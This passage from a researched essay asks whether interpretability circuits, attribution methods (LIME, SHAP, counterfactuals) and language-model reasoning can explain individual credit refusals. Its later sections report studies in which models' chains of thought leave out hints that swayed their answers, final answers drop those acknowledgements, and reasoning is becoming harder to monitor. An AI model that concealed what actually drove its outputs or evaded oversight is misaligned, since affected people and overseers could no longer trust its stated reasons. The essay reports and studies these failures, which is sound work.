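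A one-way transfer is ambiguous because one mechanism may include the other. Some tasks showed no problem. In a pattern-completion task, for example, all nine pairs of variants transferred both ways.

A prompt's phrasing can affect the circuit found for it, even when people would consider the task identical. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts testing subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between them. Since people can phrase a task in unlimited ways, the researchers doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it. Franco and Rohr (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, used another method and found similar clusters on a task involving indirect objects. The same components took part across clusters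 but received systematically different signals.

However, circuits that look different may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence of words, changing only how common the words were. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core that most word groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues also trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests told the rules apart.

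Low overlap alone is therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms. This weakens the argument from phrasing, which rests largely on overlap. It affects the results of Rai and colleagues less, because they tested whether each circuit worked on the other variant's prompts.

A circuit can also recur across many cases without explaining much about any of them. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared six tasks in five models. When they built circuits from large components, a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit belonged to a common set for the task. But removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. Citing such a circuit would therefore do little to explain why a lender refused an applicant. Circuits built from individual neurons were specific to their tasks, but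 a median of only 3.9% of each prompt's circuit recurred across the task.

### When analysts disagree

To check a circuit, an auditor has to choose a scoring method, an ablation method, a metric, a circuit size and several other settings. Mahale used only options from published software and ran 15,840 combinations of them for GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. In 8,279 combinations, no circuit met the rule for choosing a size. For each of the other 7,561, a fixed program turned the circuit into a statement for regulators about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread.

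Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) placed the behaviour in the model's early layers, the first stages of its processing, and the second most common (28.5%) placed it in the late layers. Fixing the metric, the most influential choice, still left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement. Under the strictest controls, Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, and 27.1% of pairs disagreed.

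That last figure is an average of very different results. With a slightly more detailed version of the statement, 34% to 58% of pairs disagreed at every circuit size up to 2,000 connections, while circuits of 5,000 or more connections always produced the same statement.

A comparison with random circuits shows how easily size can mislead:

| Circuits compared | Disagreement, discovered circuits | Disagreement, random circuits |
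|---|---|---|
| All sizes together | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Equal sizes only | 27.5% | 42.3% |

The discovered circuits are clearly more stable than random circuits of the same size, which means they contain information about the model. They look less stable when circuits of all sizes are pooled, because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component of the model and so always leads to the same statement.

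Makou and colleagues' work suggests the possible defence that the analysts found interchangeable versions of one mechanism and merely described them differently. Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right. The pairs agreed on 60% of prompts, barely more than chance would produce given how often each circuit was right. This is less damaging than it sounds, because a careful analyst would reject the worst circuits before writing a statement about them. A third of the 7,561 circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits got only about half of the answers right. But disagreement was just as common among circuits with 1,000 or 2,000 connections, so poor circuits can't be the whole explanation.

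Mahale's study covers one small model and one task, and a planned repetition on a second model had not yet been run when it was published. Li and Subramani provide some support from larger models. Two scoring methods they used produced circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23 on average, where 1 means identical. Circuits that one of those methods produced for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

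Choosing the circuit with the best faithfulness score won't reliably settle such disagreements. Geng and colleagues took pairs of equally large circuits from four discovery methods and compared their scores with how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model on new prompts. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score matched fewer of the model's answers.

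The researchers blame the ablation, which feeds the remaining parts signals they would not normally receive. A circuit can then score well because it handles those unusual signals. Restoring some of the normal signals in 100 persistent cases corrected the ranking in 96. Some conflict between the two measures is natural, because the score compares the probabilities of all possible answers and the check compares only the top one. The losses were often small when both measures used signals from other prompts, but much larger when the score came from setting signals to zero. On one task with zeroed signals, the share of prompts on which the favoured circuit matched the model was 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

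### Proposed remedies

One response is to keep only the parts of a circuit that still appear when the examples change. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, randomly delete some of the examples, find a circuit from the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep a part if it appears in nearly all the resulting circuits and discard it if it appears in hardly any. If the results are mixed, they make no decision and leave the part out of the circuit.

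They prove, with 99.9% confidence, that each decision to keep or discard a part would stay the same after up to *r* additions, deletions or replacements of examples:

*r* = log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*, rounded down

*p* is the probability of deleting each example and *τ* is the share of agreement required. With the paper's usual settings for image models, *p* = 0.6 and *τ* = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. Larger sets of examples allow the guarantee to cover more changes, up to 59 in the paper's experiments. On three GPT-2 tasks, the certified circuits had 38% to 75% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were as accurate.

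The guarantee would reassure an auditor who worried that the lender had picked convenient applications for its study. But in Mahale's experiment, the sample of prompts was the least important of the analyst's choices, and holding it fixed lowered disagreement by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The guarantee also doesn't establish that the circuit explains any particular output. Anani and colleagues report that, on a set of unusually difficult photographs, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time. That accuracy may be useful for classifying images, but it means the circuits and the model gave different answers on at least 87% of the photographs.

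Rai, Geva and Yao propose grouping prompts on which similar connections score highly, then finding one circuit for each group. Their method separated different tasks perfectly. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. In four of those pairs, the new circuits clearly covered different variants. For the other pairs, the method did not consistently reveal more structure than random grouping.

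For the lender, a successful grouping would put the applicants who met only rule T in one group with its own circuit. That would be an improvement on "mainly utilisation". The lender would still have to decide which group a new applicant belonged to, a problem Rai and colleagues leave for future work.

Others want the field to adopt auditing standards. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later showed that both were partly right but that their methods had made their results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results, from which researchers could develop guidelines, such as testing a method on random models and reporting where it fails. They warn against treating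 such guidelines as proof that a study is correct. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey, likewise lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of relying on this research for safety.

Mahale suggests that analysts list every defensible combination of settings, and that a company be allowed to file a statement only if a large enough share of them produce it. The most common GPT-2 statement came from 41.1% of combinations, well below 80%, the loosest threshold considered. This rule would expose fragile claims, but a claim that passed could still be false, because analysts can agree when they all use the same misleading score. Geng and colleagues' results show that this is a real possibility. Zhang and colleagues make a recommendation that is more useful for individual decisions, which is to report separately how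 often a circuit reproduces a model's right answers and how often it reproduces the model's particular wrong answers.

### Consequences for the substitution argument

Circuit studies most weaken the premise that a finding about the model holds in the case at hand. A circuit can have a faithfulness of 0.956 and still miss 85% of the model's mistakes, and a circuit from one version of a task often fails on another. The average score reveals neither problem, so a lender would have to check the circuit on the disputed application. If the circuit approves an applicant the model refused, it has left out something that affected the decision. If it also refuses, it has passed a necessary test, but the lender still can't be sure that the model reached its refusal in the same way.

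The premise that someone else can check the finding is also doubtful, at least for circuits as researchers now produce them. An auditor could reproduce a circuit if the exact settings were published, but an equally competent auditor using other reasonable settings might reach a contradictory conclusion. Li and Subramani's results weaken the premise that the finding is specific enough, because circuits built from large components look much alike across tasks.

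The evidence is more mixed on whether the findings are true of the model at all. Discovered circuits are more stable than random ones of the same size, and Makou and colleagues found a shared core behind circuits that looked different. A circuit may therefore be a reasonable, if incomplete, account of how a model usually does a task. Most of the evidence comes from small models and narrow tasks with known right answers, and the largest models in these studies had about eight billion parameters. Nobody has shown that circuits in larger models making real credit decisions are more reliable, and a lender that wanted to rely on a circuit would have to supply that evidence.

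## Attributing one decision to its inputs

A circuit describes how a model handles many cases, so someone still has to show that it applies to the disputed one. Other methods alter the disputed application, run the model on each altered copy and use the results to identify which of the applicant's details mattered. They don't need access to the model's internals. The best known are LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations.

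### How the methods work

LIME approximates the model around one application with a simple weighted sum:

1. Make several hundred copies of the application, removing a random selection of features from each.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. Find the numbers *φ* that make *φ*₀ + *φ*₁*z*₁ + *φ*₂*z*₂ + … match the model's outputs as closely as possible, where *z*₁ is 1 if the copy keeps feature 1 and 0 if it doesn't, and so on.

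The numbers *φ*₁, *φ*₂ and so on are the features' scores.

The averaging over orders that SHAP uses comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features and the winnings are the model's output. If an analyst removes every feature and then restores them one at a time, the Shapley value of feature *j* is its average effect when it returns:

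*φⱼ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] · [ *v*(*S* and *j*) − *v*(*S*) ]

*S* is a set of features already restored, *v*(*S*) is the output with only those features, and *d* is the number of features. The sum runs over every set that leaves out feature *j*, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*. The values always add up to the difference between the output for the full application and the output with everything removed. Because *d* features have 2*ᵈ* combinations, software often estimates the values. KernelSHAP estimates them by fitting a weighted sum, as LIME does, but with weights derived from the Shapley formula.

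A counterfactual explanation gives no scores. It is the closest input that would have led to a different decision:

minimise ‖*v*‖ subject to *c*(*x* + *v*) ≠ *c*(*x*)

Here *x* is the application, *v* is the change to it, ‖*v*‖ is the size of that change and *c* is the decision. At the invented lender, the answer for someone who meets both rules might be "utilisation of 80% and a one-year-old file". The analyst has to define size, for instance by deciding how many percentage points of utilisation count the same as a one-month wait.

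The table compares the scores for two refused applicants. The LIME column uses assumed weights of 1 for the intact application, 0.5 for each copy with one factor removed and 0.1 for the copy with both removed.

| Applicant | Factors scored | Removing one at a time | LIME | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets U and T | Rule U; rule T | 0; 0 | 0.2; 0.2 | 0.5; 0.5 |
| Meets only T | Young file; no earlier loan | 1; 1 | 0.8; 0.8 | 0.5; 0.5 |

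For the applicant who meets both rules, removing either rule alone leaves the refusal in place, so neither gets any credit. The Shapley method clearly improves on this by adding the rules back in each possible order and averaging the credit. The first rule added back gets all the credit, so each rule averages half.

But the other applicant's two facts also get half each, even though changing either one would lead to approval. The applicant who meets both rules would still be denied after changing only one fact. An applicant couldn't tell from the Shapley values which situation they were in, but a counterfactual explanation would make it clear.

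The scores also depend on how the analyst groups the facts. If we split rule T into the young file and the lack of an earlier loan, then for the applicant who meets both rules, utilisation gets a Shapley value of 2/3 and the other two facts get 1/6 each. Rule T's combined share falls from a half to a third, although the model and the application are the same.

### What counts as removing a feature

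Nobody can apply with no utilisation at all, so an analyst who "removes" it has to put something in its place or change the model. There are several ways to do this:

- use a fixed reference value, such as utilisation of 30%
- average the model's output over values taken from other applicants, as the most widely used version of SHAP does
- average only over applicants who share this person's other details
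- retrain the model without the feature

The choice affects the scores. If we average over all 1,000 applicants, each rule gets 0.4 instead of 0.5 for the applicant who meets both. The model refuses 20% of all applicants, so only 0.8 is left to divide between the two rules.

Some replacements produce applicants who could not exist, such as one whose card utilisation has changed but whose balance and limit have not. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, therefore treat the three figures as one block. They also point out that removing utilisation takes away no information if the balance and limit remain. Similarly, if a file records one missed payment in two places, each record seems to contribute nothing when it is removed and the other stays. Averaging over the possible orders of removal gives each record half the credit.

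The result also depends on the scale used for averaging. Analysts often work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. Sudjianto and Burakov give an example with two equally likely cases whose log-odds are 0 and 4. The average is 2, but averaging the two probabilities and converting the result to log-odds gives 1.05.

### A test with known answers

An attribution is hard to check when nobody knows the right answer. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, avoided this problem by choosing in advance which words should determine the decision. The experiment used six small decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Each model read a routine medical note, such as one about mild sunburn, and an instruction to treat the case as an emergency if the note contained a code word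 like "saffron". Some rules required either of two code words, and others required both.

Delaunay kept only cases in which the model had followed the rule, then measured what share of each method's top-ranked words were code words:

| Rule | Removing one at a time | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| Either of two is enough | 0.640 | 0.744 | 0.982 |
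| Any of three is enough | 0.663 | 0.494 | 0.968 |
| Both of two needed | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.970 |

All the methods did well when every code word was necessary, but only the Shapley method still found nearly all of the code words when they were redundant. One reason is that removing some of the evidence hardly changes a probability close to 1. In Delaunay's illustration, removing one of two redundant cues lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. In a note about a stroke, removing any single word changed the probability by less than 0.01. One-at-a-time removal ranked the patient's reading glasses third and left slurred speech out of the top five.

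KernelSHAP finds the code words but can't show whether one would have been enough. Delaunay's solution takes four runs of the model, with both words, each word alone, and neither:

interaction = *v*(both) − *v*(first only) − *v*(second only) + *v*(neither)

The result is −1 for rules U and T, either of which is enough on its own, and +1 for the young file and the missing loan, which the lender's model needs together. In the experiment, the sign was correct in 98% to 100% of evaluations.

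Delaunay also asked four AI models to predict another model's decisions from its explanations. When given ordinary attributions, they almost always failed on notes that contained only one of two required code words. Adding the signs of the interactions raised overall accuracy from 80.0% to 98.2% for one model and from 74.5% to 96.4% for another, but the other two hardly improved.

The planted rules were unusually clear-cut, and the result for two redundant code words is based on 15 different notes. On yes-or-no questions about ordinary sentences, a weighted sum described one model's probabilities very poorly, with a median fit of 0.028, where 1 is perfect. KernelSHAP can therefore find a clear-cut trigger, but its scores may describe an ordinary decision badly.

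### How one bank would choose its reasons

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo turned Shapley values into a procedure for writing adverse action notices, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
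2. Calculate the difference between the two applicants' scores, in log-odds of default.
3. Combine closely correlated features into one factor.
4. Divide the difference among the factors with Shapley values, using the reference applicant's figures for whatever is removed.
5. Give the factors with the largest shares as the reasons.

With two factors, the share of the first is

*E*₁ = ½ [*f*(*D*₁, *D*₂) − *f*(*A*₁, *D*₂)] + ½ [*f*(*D*₁, *A*₂) − *f*(*A*₁, *A*₂)]

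where *f* is the score, *D* stands for the declined applicant's figures and *A* for the approved reference's. The formula switches the first factor from one applicant's value to the other's, once with the second factor at the declined value and once at the approved value, and averages the two effects. The calculation remains practical with up to about 20 features.

Nair and colleagues tried the procedure on simulated credit card data, with a model that refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default exceeds 25%. They compared one refused applicant, at 85.8%, with a reference applicant at 1.6%. These were the largest shares of the difference:

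| Features scored separately | Share | Features grouped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts at least 30 days late, past year | 31.3% | Late payments | 75.7% |
| Amount past due | 28.9% | Age of credit history | 30.2% |
| Age of credit history | 26.5% | | |
| Accounts late, past six months | 16.6% | | |

The grouped shares add up to more than 100% because other factors counted slightly in the applicant's favour. If the notice has room for two reasons, using separate scores would lead the bank to mention late payments twice and leave out the applicant's short credit history. Grouping prevents this and also avoids unrealistic combinations, such as several late accounts with nothing past due.

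Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of a refusal notice justifies choosing a reference applicant close to the approval line, because the notice should show where the application fell short. The bank's procedure permits this, but the example uses a much safer applicant, with a risk of 1.6% against a limit of 25%.

Shanklin and colleagues find no such justification for the way Shapley values divide joint effects. In their example, a short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally between credit history and utilisation, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting the utilisation figure alone would remove the whole 4, more than correcting either listed factor would. If the utilisation figure were wrong, the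 notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. They don't recommend scoring each factor by its individual effect instead, because when any one of several factors is enough to produce an effect, each would score zero.

Even among people near the approval line, the choice of reference group can change which factor is largest. Sudjianto, who helped to design the bank's procedure, and Burakov simulated an applicant with a recent serious late payment and utilisation of 53%. When they compared the applicant with a broad sample of people who had only just passed, the late payment was the largest factor. They then compared the same applicant, using the same model, with people who had also only just passed but whose payment histories were more like the applicant's. Utilisation in that group averaged 27%, and card borrowing became the largest factor.

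Sudjianto and Burakov say that neither comparison follows from the Shapley method. A bank could therefore try several defensible comparisons and send the most convenient reason. If the bank chose and recorded its comparison group in advance, an auditor could at least notice if it later used a different one.

### Explanations that can mislead

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues designed a basic test of these maps. They replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, working back from the output to the input, and checked whether the map changed. A map that explains what the network has learned should change a great deal when that learning is erased, but some maps barely changed.

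Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because an explanation can depend on the model and still misstate what the model does. Iyer also found that the test doesn't work for explanations built into a forecasting model.

Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest company can hide a model's bias from LIME and SHAP. Both methods rely on the model's outputs for artificial inputs, which often look unlike real ones. A model can discriminate against real applicants but produce harmless outputs for the artificial inputs, so the explanation looks harmless too. More realistic artificial inputs reduce this weakness, but Delaunay notes that for text this requires a language model to write them, which adds computation and randomness.

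Honest companies have to deal with attribution methods that disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues named this "the disagreement problem" in a 2024 paper on explanations in practice. For example, on Delaunay's stroke note, one-at-a-time removal ranked "minutes" first, LIME ranked "droop" first, and KernelSHAP ranked "slurred" first, with "ambulance" second. A doctor would find two of the three top-ranked words plausible, but that doesn't settle which word most affected the model's output.

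### How much one explanation can establish

People who receive an attribution usually want to know what would happen if they changed something. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that they often can't learn this from an attribution. The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output being explained and a baseline, and linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each.

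Suppose a model uses only utilisation, and its average prediction is a 5% risk of default. An applicant at 85% utilisation gets a prediction of 12%, so utilisation has a score of +7 percentage points. Two models could both produce these figures even if the risk is still rising at 85% in the first, but peaks at 70% utilisation and then falls in the second. Paying the card down to 75% would lower the applicant's predicted risk under the first model but raise it under the second.

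Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for a flexible enough class of models, any attribution is compatible with opposite behaviour near the applicant, so someone who has only the attribution can do no better than guess which way the prediction would move. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related failure for much simpler functions, with a single group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for attributions that score whole groups, which supports the bank's decision to group features.

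In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask whether an explanation reveals anything about a model beyond the output it explains. They start with all models of a given type that would give this applicant this output, then keep only those that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of outputs on a random sample of other applicants than the starting set could. Otherwise, the reader has learned nothing from it about how the model treats anyone else.

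| Explanation | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Uninformative | Informative |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the closest | Uninformative | Informative |
| Closest counterfactual | Informative | Informative |

A decision tree of unlimited depth can make an exception for a tiny group of applicants. It can therefore produce almost any explanation for one person without changing its decisions about any other finite set of people. Collecting any finite number of explanations doesn't solve this problem.

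The closest counterfactual is different because it reveals something about a whole region: everyone nearer to the applicant than that counterfactual must get the same decision as the applicant. But the software used in practice searches for a close counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest. The paper first appeared in 2025, and its November 2026 revision uses a new definition of "informative" that, according to the paper, strengthens the negative results.

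These theorems are a serious objection to treating a refusal letter as a guide to the model, but a weaker one to treating it as the reason for one refusal. In the case of the applicant whose 19% utilisation a credit agency recorded as 91%, the lender could rerun the application with the correct figure. If the model then approves it, the applicant has the fact needed for a complaint. That fact is uninformative under Günther and colleagues' definition because it concerns a single point. Their definition also covers only what a reader can rule out with certainty, and they leave probabilistic claims to future work.

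Applicants who want to improve their chances are in a worse position. A letter saying that utilisation of 30% would have been enough doesn't imply that 25% would have been. If the lender guaranteed that lower utilisation never counts against anyone whose other details stay the same, the letter would cover every figure below 30% too. Günther and colleagues likewise recommend giving people information about the model, such as how complex it is, along with the explanation. Here a model-level finding makes the case-level reason more useful without replacing it.

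### Models simple enough to explain themselves

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop using post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions because these explanations can be "misleading and often wrong". She recommended using models that people can follow directly instead.

The invented lender could do this with a scorecard. It would give 2 points for utilisation above 80%, 1 for a file under a year old and 1 for having no earlier loan, and refuse anyone with 2 or more. These points reproduce rules U and T exactly. Someone who meets both rules has 4 points and must lose 3, so paying off the credit card isn't enough. Someone who meets only rule T has 2 points and needs to lose 1, so changing either fact is enough. The scorecard shows this difference, which the Shapley values hid, and an applicant can check the decision by hand.

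Scorecards belong to a wider class of additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature:

*f*(*x*) = *g*₁(*x*₁) + *g*₂(*x*₂) + … + *gₖ*(*xₖ*)

Each *g* can be a curve instead of a fixed number of points. The difference in score between a refused applicant and a reference applicant is then exactly the sum of the differences for each feature, with no joint effects to divide. The lender still has to choose the reference applicant, and that choice affects which reasons count as the principal ones. A curve can also be too jagged for people to follow. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative even for additive models if each curve is a decision tree of unlimited depth. Publishing the curves would solve that problem, because applicants could look up the effect of any change.

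A lender can also keep a more complex model but constrain it. Nair and colleagues argue that all credit models should respect obvious relationships. For example, more late payments should never lower the predicted risk. They also object to models whose predictions jump, such as decision trees, because two almost identical applicants on either side of a jump can get very different scores.

They compared an ordinary neural network with one that had to respect such relationships for six of its ten features. The measure is AUC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter:

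| Network | AUC on training data | AUC on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.810 | 0.787 |
| Constrained | 0.807 | 0.797 |

The constraint did not worsen predictions for new customers and may have improved them. But the test used only about 5,000 simulated customers, and a constrained neural network is still far harder to follow than a scorecard. The comparison therefore supports constraints more than it supports Rudin's full proposal. Iyer also found no trade-off in sales forecasting. Across 703 model configurations, the number of explanation checks a model passed had almost no correlation with its accuracy (0.02). A lender can find out whether there is a trade-off for its own customers by training both kinds of model on the same data and comparing them.

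A model with a built-in explanation can still make unreasonable predictions. In Iyer's main forecasting models, the forecast was always the sum of ordinary sales and the promotion's estimated effect. But on data from a supermarket chain, a deeper price cut lowered the forecast in 29% to 83% of the steps tested, depending on the model and data. A credit model with the same fault might penalise someone for paying off a card. The built-in explanation would accurately show that penalty, which would at least help the lender find the problem.

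### Testing the tools that lenders buy

Many lenders will keep their complex models and buy software to explain them. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), the US research organisation FinRegLab, working with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, tested tools that produce reasons for refusals. Shanklin and colleagues note that the study assessed the reasons by different criteria. This matters to a buyer because a tool that picks the factors with the biggest combined effect may do badly at picking those easiest to correct.

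Planted rules would make a good addition to such tests. A vendor could run its tool on a model that contains rules U and T and count the correct notices among the 200 refusals. The test should include enough applicants who meet only rule T or both rules, since a tool that always gave "utilisation" as the reason could otherwise get a high score.

A tool that does well on planted rules may still be wrong about a particular refusal by the lender's real model. To check, the lender would have to change the factors named in the notice and run the application again.

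## The reasons a language model gives for its own output

Attribution tools test a model from the outside, but a language model can also write a reason itself with little extra computation. Suppose the invented lender replaces its old model with a language model that reads each application and writes a decision. It refuses the applicant who met only rule T, and its output includes a clear paragraph attributing the refusal to a short credit history. The lender could paste that paragraph into the refusal letter. Whether the paragraph is faithful depends partly on when the model wrote it.

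### Reasons before the answer and after it

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. The model produces one word or part of a word at a time, and each depends on all the text before it, including what the model has already written. If the model writes "the file is only ten months old" and then "refuse", the first phrase is part of the input that led to the second. A chain of thought can therefore be part of the process that produces a decision, unlike an attribution score.

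But the text may not have affected the decision. The model's activations may have favoured refusal before it wrote anything, so that it would have refused whatever the text said. The text can also leave out something that did affect the decision, such as the applicant's postcode.

A justification requested after a decision cannot have influenced it. It may still be accurate, because the same model is processing the same application, and whatever made the decision depend on the age of the file may also shape the explanation. But the model can just as easily produce convincing text from what it learned about refusal letters in general, like the letter-writing program that gave high balances as the reason for a rule T refusal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists such post-hoc rationalisation among the transparency failures of AI agents, along with loan decisions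 that nobody can audit.

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought affected a model's answer by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023, by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. The answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others, so finding that it did for mathematics problems is little evidence that it would for loan applications.

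### The hint experiment

Most measurements use a different test, which Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023. They added a clue favouring one answer to a prompt, for instance by attributing that answer to an expert. The clue swayed the models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. The version now in common use has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
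3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted one.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The first three steps rerun a case with one change, so they give good evidence that the hint caused the new answer. Researchers then know one real cause of the output and can look for it in the text.

Chen and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, one of general academic knowledge and one of graduate-level science. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so an auditor can't assume that a long explanation is complete.

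Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, including several released around the start of 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints. The five hints that added text changed 10,276 answers. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found that the model acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Model size explained little of this variation. For example, two models with 32 billion parameters acknowledged the hint in 56.3% and 81.0% of cases.

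A second grading method searched the reasoning for telltale words such as "professor" and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other AI judges. The two methods often disagreed:

| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
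| An expert believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from a key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The largest gap, on expert opinions, probably arises because the two methods counted different things. The word search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Only the word search would count a text that mentions the professor's view and then argues for the same answer on other grounds. A refused applicant needs the test for reliance, because a letter that mentions the true reason in passing but attributes the refusal to something else would still mislead.

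The studies are also hard to compare because their methods differ. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Chen and colleagues' study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model explain the difference. A lender cannot infer from these percentages how often its own model fails to mention something that influenced its output on a real application.

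Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer that a user would see. A rough word search found acknowledgements of the hint in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time and in the final answer about 28.6% of the time. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the answers may have omitted it only because they were brief, since the prompt just asked the models to select an option. Either way, a lender that kept only the final answers would lose most of the evidence.

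### Influences that arrive in a file

In hint experiments, the hint usually appears next to the question. A lender's system is more likely to fetch a credit report or bank statements through a software tool. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models ...*, tested whether this difference matters. They gave 15 open-weight models opinion questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's own views. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails. It came, in the same wording, either in the user's message or through a tool.

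Gema and colleagues counted how many answers followed the user's views, and how many of those came with reasoning that recorded a decision to do so. If half of all answers follow the user's views and the reasoning records that decision in 60% of them, then 20% of all answers follow the user's views without any record of the decision in the reasoning.

In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded the decision less often when the evidence came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The reasoning was also less complete when the model had to infer the user's views from raw material. Poor reading doesn't seem to be the cause, because the 11 models that took a separate reading test identified the views correctly more than 80% of the time.

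Instructions helped only a little. Asking the models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between the two routes in seven of the 15 models, though in one of them mainly because the reasoning got worse for evidence in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

These experiments concern deference to a user's opinions, and the gap might be smaller for facts about a loan applicant. The result is still a warning for lenders, because applicants' details reach a model as raw documents fetched by a tool, much like the information in the study's least reliable condition.

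Models that fail in the same way can also produce very different chains of thought. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models that departed from a source document they were supposed to follow. In Claude Sonnet's case, 65.1% of the chains of thought contained an explicit argument that the source was misinformation before the model departed from it. GPT-4o's chains of thought typically discussed the document's structure and never mentioned overriding it. Someone reading them would notice the problem when the argument was explicit but would miss it in GPT-4o's case.

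### Reasoning that nobody can read

If a hint influenced a model's answer but the model's written reasoning doesn't mention it, the hint must have acted through the model's internal computation. Newer models can do much more of their work internally. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before companies release them. Its report on those tests, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), found that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

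One of those properties is the need to write things down. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports AISI's estimates of how long a mathematics problem models can solve without written steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models in the test solved problems of up to about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider mix of tasks, including puzzles and causal reasoning, and estimates that the model succeeds half the time on tasks of roughly 15 to 40 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 8 minutes to an hour.

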